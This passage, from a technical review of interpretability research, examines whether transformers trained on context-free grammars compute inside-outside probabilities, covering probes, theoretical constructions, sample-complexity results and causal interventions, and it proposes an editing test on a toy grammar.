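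Any model that exploits correlations within blocks might attend in blocks, so the attention maps alone are weak evidence for belief propagation. The order across layers is more specific evidence. This order was much less clear in the networks trained to predict the root. Their output layer reads all 16 hidden states at once, so they don't have to collect information at one position, whereas the masked model must predict from the hidden state at the masked token.

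Garnier-Brun and colleagues tested what the layers encode by freezing the masked model and training probes to predict each leaf's ancestors from one hidden state at a time. Each combination of layer and ancestor level had its own probe, with 64 hidden units, trained on 16,384 labelled sentences. Each layer's hidden states predicted ancestors accurately up to the corresponding level of the tree, and accuracy fell for higher ancestors. For example, the second block's states were informative about parents and grandparents but less so about the levels above.

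A probe that reads a single state can't reconstruct a high ancestor from the leaf alone, because the ancestor depends on the whole block of leaves below it. Attention must already have brought that information together. Garnier-Brun and colleagues also ran three checks on whether the probes were doing the work themselves:

- Probes of the same size, trained on the same sentences, did much better on some layers than on others, so the difference must come from the layers.
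- When they trained the probes only on the first and last positions and tested them on all 16, some accuracy was lost but the order across layers remained.
- In models trained on filtered data, the probes recovered ancestors only up to the level where filtering began. With k = 2, for instance, they could name the two levels above the leaves but not the top of the tree.

The last check is the most convincing. Every test sentence was a full tree, so the top symbols were present. The probes failed because training had never required the models to compute these symbols.

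The masked model also encoded the root in a usable form. After masked training, a network needed far fewer labelled examples to learn to predict the root, even with its encoder weights frozen.

However, like Allen-Zhu and Li's probes, these probes test for the correct symbol rather than a probability. Finding graded messages would require probing on sentences with missing words, where the ancestors are uncertain.

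Doshi and colleagues came closer to this with autoregressive models, where the words still to come are always missing. They calculated the upward and downward messages at each position and arranged them as the layers of a theoretical network, one step per layer. They then used only linear maps to predict each theoretical layer from each layer of a trained transformer. The errors were low where the corresponding messages should be, and the pattern of errors resembled the one they got by predicting the theoretical layers from one another.

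The theoretical network fit better when each upward message faded by half per layer after its use instead of being deleted at once. This makes sense for a transformer, since its residual connections carry old information forward. Of the published probes, these come closest to testing for inside and outside probabilities themselves, but they cover only trees of known shape, and the comparison has no untrained network as a baseline.

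### How four blocks can be enough

For 16 words, the general construction of Zhao and colleagues needs 31 layers. A known tree shape reduces this to seven or eight steps, depending on how one counts the root, with about four going up the tree and four going down. The trained model has only four blocks, so it can't be running the upward pass and then the downward pass at one step per block.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues show how both passes could fit. Consider the path from a masked leaf up to the root. At each level m, counted from the leaf, the path's node has a sibling with an upward message uₘ. Combined with the grammar, this message gives a 4×4 table Tₘ of how strongly each parent symbol a supports each child symbol b on the path:

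$$T_m(a,b)=\sum_c \Pr(a\to b\,c)\;u_m(c)$$

(If the sibling is on the left, the rule is a→c b.) With p₀ as the list of root probabilities, the prediction for the leaf is proportional to the matrix product

$$p_0\,T_4\,T_3\,T_2\,T_1$$

The standard downward pass multiplies from left to right. It stores only one number per symbol at each step, but it can't start until T₄ is ready, and T₄ depends on a message from the other half of the sentence. Matrix multiplication is associative, so the network can start from the right instead. T₁ depends only on the neighbouring leaf, which is available immediately. By the time the network has computed T₂T₁, the next sibling's message is ready for T₃, and the calculation finishes when the upward pass reaches the root.

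For a vocabulary of q symbols, a partial product such as T₂T₁ takes q² numbers to store, while the downward pass needs only q. Each hidden state in the construction contains this product, the upward message for the leaf's current ancestor, the message from that ancestor's sibling, and the leaf's position in the tree. With four symbols and four levels, this comes to q² + 2q + 4 = 28 numbers, well within the 128 of the trained model's hidden states.

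With one masked word, the table has only one non-zero entry for each candidate symbol, because the rules are unambiguous. The construction then amounts to following the four possible complete sentences up the tree in parallel.

The construction also divides the work within a block differently from Zhao and colleagues' design. Attention depends only on position. In block m, each leaf attends equally to all the leaves under its ancestor's sibling, of which there are one, two, four and eight in successive blocks. Those leaves all hold the same message, so averaging them with softmax leaves it unchanged. One head is enough because it carries the message for all symbols together. The feed-forward network then does the multiplications, using the identity xy = ½((x+y)² − x² − y²). ReLU units can only approximate the squares, so the construction is approximate in practice.

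Garnier-Brun and colleagues present this only as a proof that four blocks can suffice. They introduced some of its ingredients to make it easy to interpret and did not impose them in training, so it isn't an exact explanation of what the trained network does. One of their experiments is also evidence against a strict correspondence between blocks and levels. When the task was to name the root, networks with three blocks did about as well as those with four, and only the one-block network needed much more data. Doshi and colleagues found that the correspondence is also flexible in deeper networks, where transformers with more layers than steps spread the same sequence of steps over the available layers.

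An autoregressive model can also predict almost optimally with only as many layers as the tree has levels. The five-layer model in *Deep Latents, Long Memory* predicts sentences from trees with five levels, for which an upward and a downward pass would take nine steps. Its loss was within 0.007 of the optimum at every position in the sentence. This result comes from one grammar and one training run, but it suggests that trained autoregressive transformers can compress the two passes into fewer layers too.

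### U-Nets and proofs about trees

The two passes are easier to see in a U-Net, a convolutional network for images whose first half repeatedly shrinks the image and whose second half expands it again. Skip connections copy intermediate results from the first half to the second. *U-Nets as Belief Propagation* (Mei, 2025) proved that such a network can approximate belief propagation when the task is to remove random noise from the leaves of a tree. The first half computes the messages from the leaves to the root, and the second half computes the messages back to the leaves. The second pass has to exclude each node's own contribution from the message it receives, and it does this using the first-pass values copied by the skip connections. Inferring the root's label requires only the first pass, so an ordinary convolutional network is enough.

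A U-Net has the tree's shape built in, because its pooling layers combine fixed groups of neighbours. A transformer has to learn from the data which positions belong together, even when the grouping never changes. The ordered attention blocks of Garnier-Brun and colleagues are therefore more informative than a similar pattern in a U-Net would be.

Mei's theorem also requires the children of a node to be independent of one another given their parent, and every parent symbol to be able to produce every child symbol. Few PCFGs satisfy these conditions. In the three-word grammar, D produces either A B or B A, so its left child determines its right child. Siblings are also correlated in the data of Garnier-Brun and colleagues. For trees that do meet the conditions, the theorem guarantees only that the outputs of the U-Net that best fits a moderately sized sample are close to those of the exact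 denoiser. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) had pointed out the same resemblance, but left open whether trained U-Nets learn a function that approximates belief propagation.

Several later papers prove related results for transformers. *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Pre-training and Multimodal Generative AI* (Oko, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses belief propagation to show that transformers can efficiently approximate the relevant functions for images and text that share a tree. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) proves that a transformer with suitable weights computes exact probabilities on any tree, if the number of passes is at least the length of the longest path between two nodes. In its experiment, a trained network's probabilities differed from the exact ones by 0.00075 on average on trees it had not seen. To do this,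 the network must have received each tree's probabilities as input, so it had to learn the algorithm but not the grammar.

*How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* (2026) constructs a transformer that parses binary PCFGs with a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the sentence length. In the paper's experiments, trained autoregressive models closely resembled this transformer in their predictions and internal representations. According to Doshi and colleagues, the result applies to trees of fixed shape and is the source of the shortcut that replaces the downward pass with one final calculation.

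*Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure* (Wu and Cai, October 2026) studies masked models that fill in several words at a time. The data comes from a mixture of trees with hidden symbols, and the network isn't given the shapes of the trees or their probabilities. The paper proves that the transformer that best fits the training sample predicts masked words accurately. The sample size needed depends on the complexity of the mixture, not on the number of possible sentences. The proof doesn't show that gradient descent finds this best fit, or that the resulting network passes messages internally.

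The mixture brings back some of the uncertainty about tree shape that Garnier-Brun and colleagues removed, but it would need too much data for a general PCFG. The required sample size grows with the number of trees in the mixture, and a 16-word sentence alone has about 9.7 million binary bracketings. The mixture must include a separate tree for each bracketing, whereas inside-outside does not have to list them.

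## How training finds the grammar, and how much data it needs

A network trained only on sentences can learn to encode phrases only if the text contains statistical evidence of them that training can use. The number of training sentences a network needs before it predicts well, called the sample complexity, gives a clue to what this evidence is. Memorising whole sentences would require a number of training sentences that grows exponentially with sentence length. Experiments on random grammars suggest that networks need far fewer because they can use correlations. Correlations between nearby words reveal the lowest hidden symbols, and correlations involving those symbols reveal the next level up.

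### Correlations on a fixed tree

The idea is easiest to see when all sentences have the same tree shape. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) trained transformers to predict the last word of such sentences. Their random grammars have v symbols at each level. Each symbol has m equally likely rules, and no two symbols can produce the same string of children.

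Two words in such a sentence are correlated only through their lowest common ancestor. The higher this ancestor is, the more random choices separate the two words and the weaker their correlation becomes. A finite training set also contains chance correlations, which shrink as the number of sentences grows. A real correlation becomes detectable once it exceeds this noise. For two words whose common ancestor is ℓ levels up, this happens at about

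$$P_\ell\propto v\,m^{2\ell-1}$$

sentences. The formula counts the choices that determine the two words: v for the ancestor, m for its rule, and m² for each level below that, since each branch has its own rule. With v = 32 and m = 8, the thresholds are roughly 256, 16,000 and 1 million sentences, so each level takes 64 times as much data as the one below it.

The transformers' test loss fell in steps as the training set grew, and the steps came near these thresholds. When Cagnetta and Wyart gave the networks a shorter context, the loss stopped falling earlier, so the gain from extra data came from using more distant words. (The steps compare networks trained on different amounts of text, whereas the staircase that Garnier-Brun and colleagues observed occurred within a training run.)

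### Random grammars with trees of varying shape

When the tree is fixed, a learner does not have to infer which words belong together. Jack Parley, Francesco Cagnetta and Matthieu Wyart let the tree vary in *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026). In their grammars, every symbol has m₂ rules that produce two symbols and m₃ rules that produce three. The rules are random, except that no two symbols can produce the same pair or triple. In the experiments, each node has two or three children with equal probability.

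With L levels, a sentence has between 2ᴸ and 3ᴸ words. With three levels, it has 8 to 27 words, typically about 16. With six levels, a typical sentence has about 244 words and about 10³⁸ possible tree shapes.

The number of rules controls ambiguity. Let f be the fraction of all possible pairs and triples that some symbol can produce, so that m₂ = fv and m₃ = fv². If the words "a b c" come from a three-way rule, "a b" is also a valid pair with probability f, in which case a bottom-up parser will find a phrase there that isn't in the true tree.

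These local ambiguities make a whole sentence ambiguous only if f is large. If a typical tree has n branching nodes, its sentence has about 2ⁿ possible tree shapes, and a random string fits each one with probability about fⁿ. The expected number of accidental trees is therefore about (2f)ⁿ. With three levels, n is about 10, which gives 0.001 accidental trees for f = 0.25 and about 6 for f = 0.6. This estimate is rough because it ignores wrong trees that reuse some of the correct phrases.

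The network is trained to name the root symbol of a complete sentence, using sentences labeled with the correct symbol. The best possible predictor is the inside algorithm, which computes the sentence's probability under each root symbol. The task doesn't require outside probabilities. If only one root symbol is possible, it doesn't require inside probabilities either, because a CKY table of possible symbols gives the answer.

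### From correlations to rules

Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart designed an algorithm that learns the rules from these labelled sentences:

1. For each pair of adjacent words, measure how its frequency varies with the root symbol. Do the same for triples.
2. Discard the pairs whose frequency hardly varies, and sort the rest into v groups with similar patterns of variation. Each group becomes a hidden symbol, and each pair in it becomes one of that symbol's rules.
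3. Correct the triples for the pairs they contain, then assign each triple to the hidden symbol whose pattern it matches, if the match is close enough.
4. Use these rules to mark every span that each hidden symbol could produce.
5. Treat adjacent marked spans as the new pairs and triples, and repeat the procedure one level higher until it reaches the root.

The second step works because the grammar is context-free, so how a hidden symbol expands doesn't depend on anything above it. Suppose a hidden symbol K can produce either "a b" or "c a", and is three times as common under one root as under another. Both pairs will then also be about three times as common under the first root, apart from occurrences that K didn't produce. Pairs that straddle the boundary between two phrases vary much less with the root.

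The third step needs a correction because a triple's pattern can come from a pair inside it. If K produces "a b", then "a b c" also varies with the root, whether or not the three words form a phrase. For each triple, the algorithm therefore subtracts 1/v times the pattern of each of its two pairs. In a test with two levels, 16 symbols and 8 million sentences, triples that overlapped with valid pairs didn't form clusters before the subtraction but separated cleanly after it.

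The fourth step fills in a CKY table with the learned rules, one level at a time. Some of the marked spans are accidental, but Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart prove that their effect on the correlations at the next level becomes negligible as the vocabulary grows. With exact correlations, the algorithm then recovers all the rules. Its table contains only yes-or-no entries, so to get inside probabilities it would also have to estimate the probability of each rule and add up the probabilities of each span's alternative derivations.

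### The predicted number of sentences

The algorithm needs enough sentences for the relevant correlations to exceed the sampling noise. The hardest part is to identify the three-way rules at the bottom of the tree, which takes about

$$P^*\simeq\Big(\frac{p_2^2}{2}\Big)^{1-L}\,v\,m_3\,m_2^{\,L-1}$$

sentences, where p₂ is the probability that a node has two children. With p₂ = ½, this simplifies to v m₃ (8m₂)ᴸ⁻¹. The upper levels contribute only the number of two-way rules, because there are far fewer of these than three-way rules. The correlation with the root is therefore strongest along paths that branch in two at every level except the last. These paths become rarer in deeper trees, which is why the formula includes the factor of 8.

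For example, with v = 16 and f = ¼, each symbol has 4 two-way and 64 three-way rules. The algorithm needs about 33,000 sentences for two levels and 1 million for three, up to a constant factor that the theory doesn't predict. Each further level multiplies the number of sentences needed by 32 and makes the typical sentence 2.5 times as long, so the number needed grows as roughly the 3.8th power of sentence length. The three-level grammar can generate about 5 × 10²⁴ different 27-word sentences, which is too many to memorise.

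### Tests on convolutional networks and transformers

Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart conjecture that a neural network with at least L layers needs about the same number of sentences as this algorithm, up to a constant. To test this, they trained networks on grammars with different values of v and divided the size of each training set by the predicted number of sentences. If the prediction is right, the learning curves for different v should then coincide.

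| f | Levels | Three-way rules per level | Predicted growth of the data | Networks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/v | 2 and 3 | v² | v² | Convolutional, transformer |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.25v³ | v⁵ | Convolutional |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 2 | 0.6v³ and 0.8v³ | v⁴ | Convolutional |

The results were consistent with the prediction in every setting, but the transformers were tested only with f = 1/v, where the prediction is hardest to tell apart from simpler explanations. Each level then has v² three-way rules, so any learner that has to see every rule a few times would also need data that grows as v². The v⁵ result is much more informative because the number of rules in that setting grows only as v³, but it covers only convolutional networks, which repeatedly combine a few neighbouring positions and so have something like a tree built in.

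The most ambiguous grammars come closest to testing for inside probabilities. Many of their sentences have several possible roots, so even a perfect predictor has some loss. For large vocabularies, the paper's formula gives a minimum loss of about 0.13 for f = 0.6 and 0.34 for f = 0.8. The convolutional networks' loss converged to this minimum, so the networks must have given the alternative roots roughly the right probabilities. But a two-level sentence has at most three trees, so they had very few tree probabilities to add up.

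Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart also built a network whose layers mirror the table of the inside algorithm, with separate filters for two-way and three-way branching. On three-level grammars it needed far less data than the transformer, and the ordinary convolutional network was in between. The data requirement grew with v in the same way for all three. A transformer can apparently learn this kind of structure, but it needs more data because none of the structure is built in.

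The argument that these networks parse is indirect. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart argue that the number of training sentences needed would grow exponentially with sentence length if the network didn't reconstruct the tree. They rely on earlier work that showed this in detail for fixed trees, and they don't probe the hidden states for phrases or probabilities. Their results explain how training could find phrase structure from sentences, but don't show that the trained network computes inside-outside probabilities.

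Gradient descent, the method that trains the networks, has also not been shown to carry out the whole algorithm. Earlier work showed that a single step can group words by their correlations, as the first round of the algorithm does. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart leave open whether a few more steps could remove the contribution of pairs from triples. It is also unclear how a network keeps track of which hidden symbols are adjacent.

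### From naming the root to predicting words

A language model never receives the root symbol as a label. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart expect next-word prediction to work in much the same way, with the next word in place of the root. The model would group pairs and triples earlier in the sentence by how they correlate with the next word, and more data would reveal longer-range correlations and symbols higher in the tree.

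Their formula doesn't cover this case, but the steps Cagnetta and Wyart found on fixed trees support the expectation. So do Parley's separate experiments on last-word prediction with varying trees, where the loss fell in stages during training. Cagnetta and Wyart also found a related pattern in Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia, where the loss with a limited context stopped improving at a training-set size they could estimate from the correlations between words.

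### Learning the parts of a recursive grammar

All these grammars have a fixed number of levels, so no phrase can contain another of its own type. Schulz and colleagues studied next-word prediction on grammars that allow such recursion, and asked whether a model learns a grammar's subgrammars one after another. A subgrammar consists of a hidden symbol and every rule that its expansion can use. In the three-word grammar, for example, D, A and B form a subgrammar that generates two-word phrases.

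They prove that a model's extra loss, its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the grammar, is a sum of contributions from the subgrammars. An autoregressive model's log probability for a sentence is the sum of its log probabilities for the words. Each phrase therefore contributes its own share, averaged over the contexts in which it can occur. The same division applies within each subgrammar, down to those that contain no others. (If a symbol has several rules, the sum also needs a term for how well the model predicts which rule comes next. The printed theorem leaves this out.)

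Recursion multiplies these contributions. Let R be the number of times that S appears in its own expansion. If the model treats each subgrammar in the same way wherever it occurs, the total is

$$D=\frac{\sum_i p_i D_i}{1-\mathbb{E}[R]}$$

where Dᵢ is the divergence for subgrammar i and pᵢ is the expected number of times it appears in an expansion of S. (The printed formula omits the pᵢ.) Take a grammar in which S becomes x with probability p and "(S and S)" otherwise. The expected value of R is 2(1−p), so the multiplier is 1/(2p−1), which is 1.25 for p = 0.9 and 5 for p = 0.6. This is simply the average number of times S occurs in a tree. The same small error costs more per sentence when the model has more chances to make it.

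Schulz and colleagues then tracked each subgrammar's contribution while training very small transformers with one to four layers. The contributions fell in parallel, which the researchers contrast with children, who master simple structures first. The theorem allows parallel learning but doesn't require it. The researchers also prove that subgrammars improve together if a training step that helps one never harms another. This condition is close to assuming the conclusion, and they haven't yet checked whether their models satisfy it.

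Parallel learning conflicts less than it seems to with the steps that Cagnetta and Wyart found. Schulz and colleagues point out that, unlike in their own work, the earlier grammars had no recursion and the models predicted only the last word. Three features of Schulz and colleagues' experiments also reduce the conflict.

- In one of the main examples, the subgrammars stand side by side in the sentence. None of them is a building block for another, so there is no reason to expect a bottom-up order.
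- When one subgrammar contains another, its loss includes the loss of the inner one. The two curves would therefore fall together to some extent even if the model were learning only the inner one.
- Most of the grammars put special words before and after each phrase. A model can then recognise large phrases from single words without first identifying the smaller phrases inside them.

Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars have no such markers, and models trained on them did learn from the bottom up, although they learned different levels partly at the same time.

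Training on one subgrammar before the full grammar lowered the final loss of some two-layer models, even though they spent less time on the full grammar. Four-layer models showed no such benefit. Starting with the subgrammar also made independently trained models more alike. For two-layer models trained on a grammar resembling Python code, the average similarity of their attention layers rose from 0.25 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure doesn't identify which features the models share, so it can't show whether they became better at computing span probabilities.

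Schulz and colleagues further tested their model's failure on deeply nested brackets by putting different strings before the open brackets: a flat series of completed brackets, a deeply nested but completed group, and an ungrammatical string. The error was almost the same in all three cases, reaching 0.16 to 0.17 at a depth of 200. The difficulty therefore comes from the brackets that are still open, and what came before them has little effect.

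Part of the explanation is that deeply nested examples are rare. In this grammar, each bracket leads to a deeper one with probability 0.8, so about 1 nest in 56,000 reaches a depth of 50, and the probability of reaching a depth of 200 is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. The model would have had to infer from shallow nests that the same rule applies at any depth. Schulz and colleagues conjecture that a transformer with two layers and two heads could handle very deep nesting with the right weights, and that gradient descent fails to find those weights.

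### Short contexts before long ones

Masked models also seem to begin with local evidence. In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer BERT model with 32 heads per layer on one of Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars, which has two rules per symbol. The loss barely changed for the first 5% of training, fell rapidly over about the next 20%, and then declined slowly.

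To find out which words the model was using, Panigrahi and colleagues hid one word and recorded the model's prediction for it, then also hid the words next to it and measured how much the prediction changed. The change grew until about step 1,000 of 8,000, in the middle of the rapid drop, and then shrank. They conclude that the model first relies on the words nearest the hidden one and later learns to use longer contexts. They found the same three phases, and a similar peak in dependence on nearby words, when they trained a larger BERT model on Wikipedia and books.

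Their second measure supports this conclusion less clearly. It is the difference between the model's prediction from the whole sentence and its prediction from a short window around the gap. This difference also shrank after step 1,000, which by itself would suggest that the model was relying less on words outside the window. Exact predictions from inside-outside would show how much a perfect model should depend on each window.

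Panigrahi and colleagues used these stages to train a smaller model with 8 heads per layer. In progressive distillation, this "student" learns to imitate a series of saved versions of the larger model, from early to late in its training. The student learned faster than one that imitated only the final version or one that learned directly from the text. When the team used only one intermediate version, the one from step 1,000 worked best. At that step, the larger model depended most on nearby words, and imitating its predictions apparently gave the student an easier task to start with.

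They also trained linear probes to read the hidden symbols from the students' final layer. The probes recovered higher-level symbols more accurately from the student trained by progressive distillation. But Panigrahi and colleagues had sharpened the larger model's probabilities before training this student on them, putting almost all the probability on the top guess. The student was therefore learning to make nearly certain predictions even where the grammar allows several words. So it could encode more of the tree even as training moved its predictions away from the probabilities that inside-outside gives for a masked word.

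## Whether the model uses the span information it holds

Probes and attention patterns can't show that a network uses an encoded tree to predict words. Stronger evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers change something inside the network and measure the effect on its predictions. They have done this for bracket languages, English syntax and hidden Markov models, but apparently not for the span probabilities of a grammar with branching trees.

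### Many attention patterns for one bracket language

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types, so "[()]" is valid but "([)]" is not. The usual way to process such a string is with a stack, which stores each opening bracket until its partner arrives. The bracket on top of the stack is the next one to close. Ebrahimi and colleagues (2020) had observed attention heads that focus on the top bracket, which suggested that transformers learn the stack method.

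Wen and colleagues limited the nesting depth and analysed two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only the type and depth of each bracket. Let s(u,v) be the score with which bracket v attends to bracket u in the second layer. They proved that, under mild assumptions, such a network can predict optimally at every length only if each matching pair satisfies

$$s(\text{open},v)-s(\text{close},v)=s(\text{open},v')-s(\text{close},v')$$

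for all closing brackets v and v′. They call this the balance condition, and they also constructed networks for which it is sufficient.

The condition arises because a completed pair has no effect on which bracket must close next, so its two contributions to the attention output have to cancel. Otherwise, each further copy of the pair would add the same vector to the output, and after layer normalisation this vector would overwhelm everything else, including the bracket on top of the stack. If the condition holds, the relative weight of the two brackets is the same for every v, so a single choice of value vectors can cancel the pair everywhere.

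Uniform attention satisfies the condition because all its scores are equal. Averaging over the string cancels the completed pairs and leaves the open brackets, and a feed-forward network can then pick out the deepest one. A transformer can therefore solve the task without its attention singling out the top of the stack.

Trained networks also learned many different solutions. Wen and colleagues used strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum nesting depth of four. All their two-layer networks predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly, but most didn't have stack-like attention. Across 40 random initialisations, the squared difference between two networks' attention patterns on the same string averaged 2.20, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Networks with attention fixed to be uniform scored above 99%.

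High accuracy didn't mean the networks had learned the general rule. They did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, and a training penalty that pushed them towards balance improved their results.

The balance condition doesn't extend to richer grammars, because a network usually can't ignore a completed phrase the way it can ignore a completed pair of brackets. In the three-word grammar, for instance, an E over the first two words means that the last word comes from B.

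The broader conclusion does carry over to larger transformers, which have even more solutions because they can leave extra layers unused. Allen-Zhu and Li's fixed-attention model also encoded deep trees without attending to phrase ends. Wen and colleagues accept that researchers can work out how a particular network operates, but they object to inferring this from a single attention pattern or weight matrix.

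### Removing information from bracket networks

No direct reply to Wen and colleagues seems to have appeared. But in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) used interventions to test which parts of such networks matter. They trained two-layer, one-head networks on languages with 20 to 40 bracket types. In their main networks, the second layer gave at least 98% of its attention to the top of the stack, and this was stable across random initialisations. The larger number of bracket types may have made direct lookup easier to learn than averaging, although the two studies also differed in other ways.

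Blocking attention to the top of the stack reduced accuracy on distant bracket pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection. The stack-like attention was therefore essential in these networks.

The hidden states also encoded nesting depth, which a probe recovered with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder languages. Removing the directions the probe used did not affect accuracy. The networks may still use depth, however, because further edits by Sharma and colleagues suggested that it helps determine where the second layer attends. They also measured accuracy only on closing brackets, while depth matters most for whether another bracket can open.

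Sharma and colleagues caution that their task requires looking up only one item, and that tasks combining several hidden variables might give different results. Inside-outside is such a task. Menon and Krueger (2024) provide the closest evidence from a PCFG in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*. They trained sparse autoencoders on models of three formal languages, including a PCFG for English. Sparse autoencoders break hidden states down into many rarely active features. Some of these features correlated with properties of the input but had no causal effect on the model's computation.

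What an edit can show also depends on which layers receive the edited state. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) removes a probe's main direction but passes the result only to the output layer. This can show whether the output layer uses that direction, but not whether later transformer layers do.

### Changing the parse of an English sentence

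Removing information shows whether a model depends on it, but not how the model uses it. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) instead changed the encoded parse from one valid reading of a sentence to another. One of their test sentences was "The woman saw the boy and the dog ? falling." The missing word is "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" starts a new clause.

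They trained probes to predict, from BERT's hidden states, how far apart two words are in the dependency tree. They then ran BERT up to a chosen layer, adjusted its hidden states by gradient descent until the probe's distances matched one of the two parses, and ran the remaining layers as usual. This method changed the parse without changing the words.

In a test of 243 sentences, using a three-layer probe to edit towards the plural parse at any of layers 6 to 14 made plural verbs significantly more likely. In a second set of 60 sentences, such as "When the dog scratched the vet ? ran", edits at layers 4 to 13 similarly favoured adverbs over nouns. The probabilities compare only a short list of candidate words, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

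Edits based on probes for a word's depth in the tree had no consistent effect, although those probes were accurate. Edits based on any of the probes also had no consistent effect on a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions. Tucker and colleagues suggest that the question-answering model may not use the syntax it encodes, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it.

Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on GPT-2, which has to process unfinished sentences. In "Even though the band left the party", "the party" may be the object of "left" or the subject of a new clause. They trained probes to predict the actions of a stack-based parser, then used the probes to push the hidden states towards each reading.

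The largest effect was at layer 2 of the smallest GPT-2, where edits towards the new-clause reading made a matching continuation, such as "went on", about eight times as likely on average. (The paper equates this with 3 nats, but a factor of eight is 3 bits, or 2.1 nats.) Eisape and colleagues still call the effects small in absolute terms, which is consistent with an eightfold increase if the continuation was unlikely to begin with.

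Of the three probes, only the one that used the two words on top of the parser's stack produced edits that changed the model's predictions as expected. Another probe, which could attend to the whole prefix, predicted the parser's actions better, but its edits failed. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether editing the quantity it reads will change the model's predictions.

Both experiments are good evidence that some language models use syntax when they predict words. But the experiments switch between whole parses, and for English nobody can calculate how much the predictions should change.

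### Edits with a known right answer

Hidden Markov models make that calculation possible. The best predictor for such a model tracks a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the words so far. Using data from interacting agents, *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) replaced the belief about one agent in a transformer's activations with the belief from a different sequence. The transformer's predictions then matched the exact answer for the new belief almost as closely as its normal predictions match the exact answer for the original belief. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* reports similar shifts in Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model, but none when the injected belief was random.

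These edits come close to changing an outside probability. A hidden Markov model is equivalent to a PCFG whose trees always branch to the right, and its belief state is a rescaled list of outside probabilities for the rest of the sentence. However, each sentence has only one possible bracketing under such a grammar, so the network never has to compare bracketings.

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have edited inside or outside probabilities in a transformer trained on an ambiguous grammar. Parley uses only probes in one of the most recent studies of inside-outside in transformers.

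### A test on "x x y"

The three-word grammar can illustrate how such an experiment would work. Hide the first word of "x x y", and let r be the probability of the grouping ? (x y), which is 0.435 without that word. Under this grouping, A produces the hidden word, so it is x with probability 0.9. Under the other grouping, (? x) y, A and B are equally likely, so the probability is 0.55. Inside-outside therefore gives x the probability

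$$0.9\,r+0.55\,(1-r)=0.702$$

If a network encodes r and uses it this way, editing the encoded value to 0.9 should raise the prediction to 0.865, and editing it to 0.1 should lower the prediction to 0.585.

A network that relies on local word patterns might predict the first word from the second alone, giving x a probability of 0.717, which is almost right. A probe might still read r from the network's hidden states, because the visible words determine r, but changing r would not affect the prediction.

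This version of the test has a weakness because r and the correct answer determine each other. A lookup table that stored only the answer, 0.702, would also appear to encode r. Editing r would then change the stored answer and move the prediction exactly as inside-outside requires.

Hiding the last word as well solves this problem, because r then affects two predictions. In "? x ?", inside-outside gives x a probability of 0.717 for the first word and 0.261 for the last. Halving the odds of the grouping ? (x ?) should lower these to 0.660 and 0.240. A network that looks up each answer from the visible word makes the same predictions before the edit. After the edit, either both of its predictions should stay the same, or only the one whose stored answer the probe had found should change.

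Inside-outside also makes a more specific prediction, because it doesn't store the odds as a single number. The prediction for the first word depends on α(D,2,3), the inside probability of D over the last two words. The prediction for the last word depends on the corresponding outside probability, β(D,2,3). Editing them separately should have these effects:

| Edit | First word is x | Last word is x |
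|---|---|---|
| None | 0.717 | 0.261 |
| Halve α(D,2,3) | 0.660 | 0.261 |
| Halve β(D,2,3) | 0.717 | 0.240 |
| Halve both | 0.660 | 0.240 |

A network that stored the odds only once could produce the first and last rows, but not the middle two. All four rows together would be strong evidence that the network stores inside and outside values separately.

A real experiment would need a larger grammar, since a network can memorise every prediction for this one. Parley's family of grammars would work if symbols could produce more than about three-eighths of all pairs and triples, because above that level sentences start to have several possible trees. Zhao and colleagues' hand-built network could be the positive control. Networks from early in Parley's training runs, whose loss matched that of a model predicting from only the two preceding words, could be the negative control.

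### Obstacles

A network may store the same information in several places. Zhao and colleagues' first construction, for example, keeps each span probability at both ends of the span. If an edit changes only one copy, the prediction may stay the same even though the network uses that information. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) proposes dropout probes to address this problem. Each training step hides a different random part of the hidden state from the probe, so the probe learns to use every part that carries the information. Edits based on the probe should then change all of those parts. Eisape and colleagues found that a high dropout rate improved their results.

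Edits can also produce hidden states that never occur normally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this often happens with a wide range of methods. It can be harmless if later layers ignore the difference. It is worse if the edit activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use but that happens to produce the expected prediction. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that, in a real network, researchers don't know which interventions succeed for the right reason.

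The choice of probe affects this risk. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests probe directions on a transformer trained on a three-state hidden Markov model, where the correct output after any edit is known, and finds that probes trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) tend to yield directions that fail the test. Copying the relevant part of a hidden state from another real sentence may be safer than editing it by gradient descent, though the combination of old and new parts can still be unusual.

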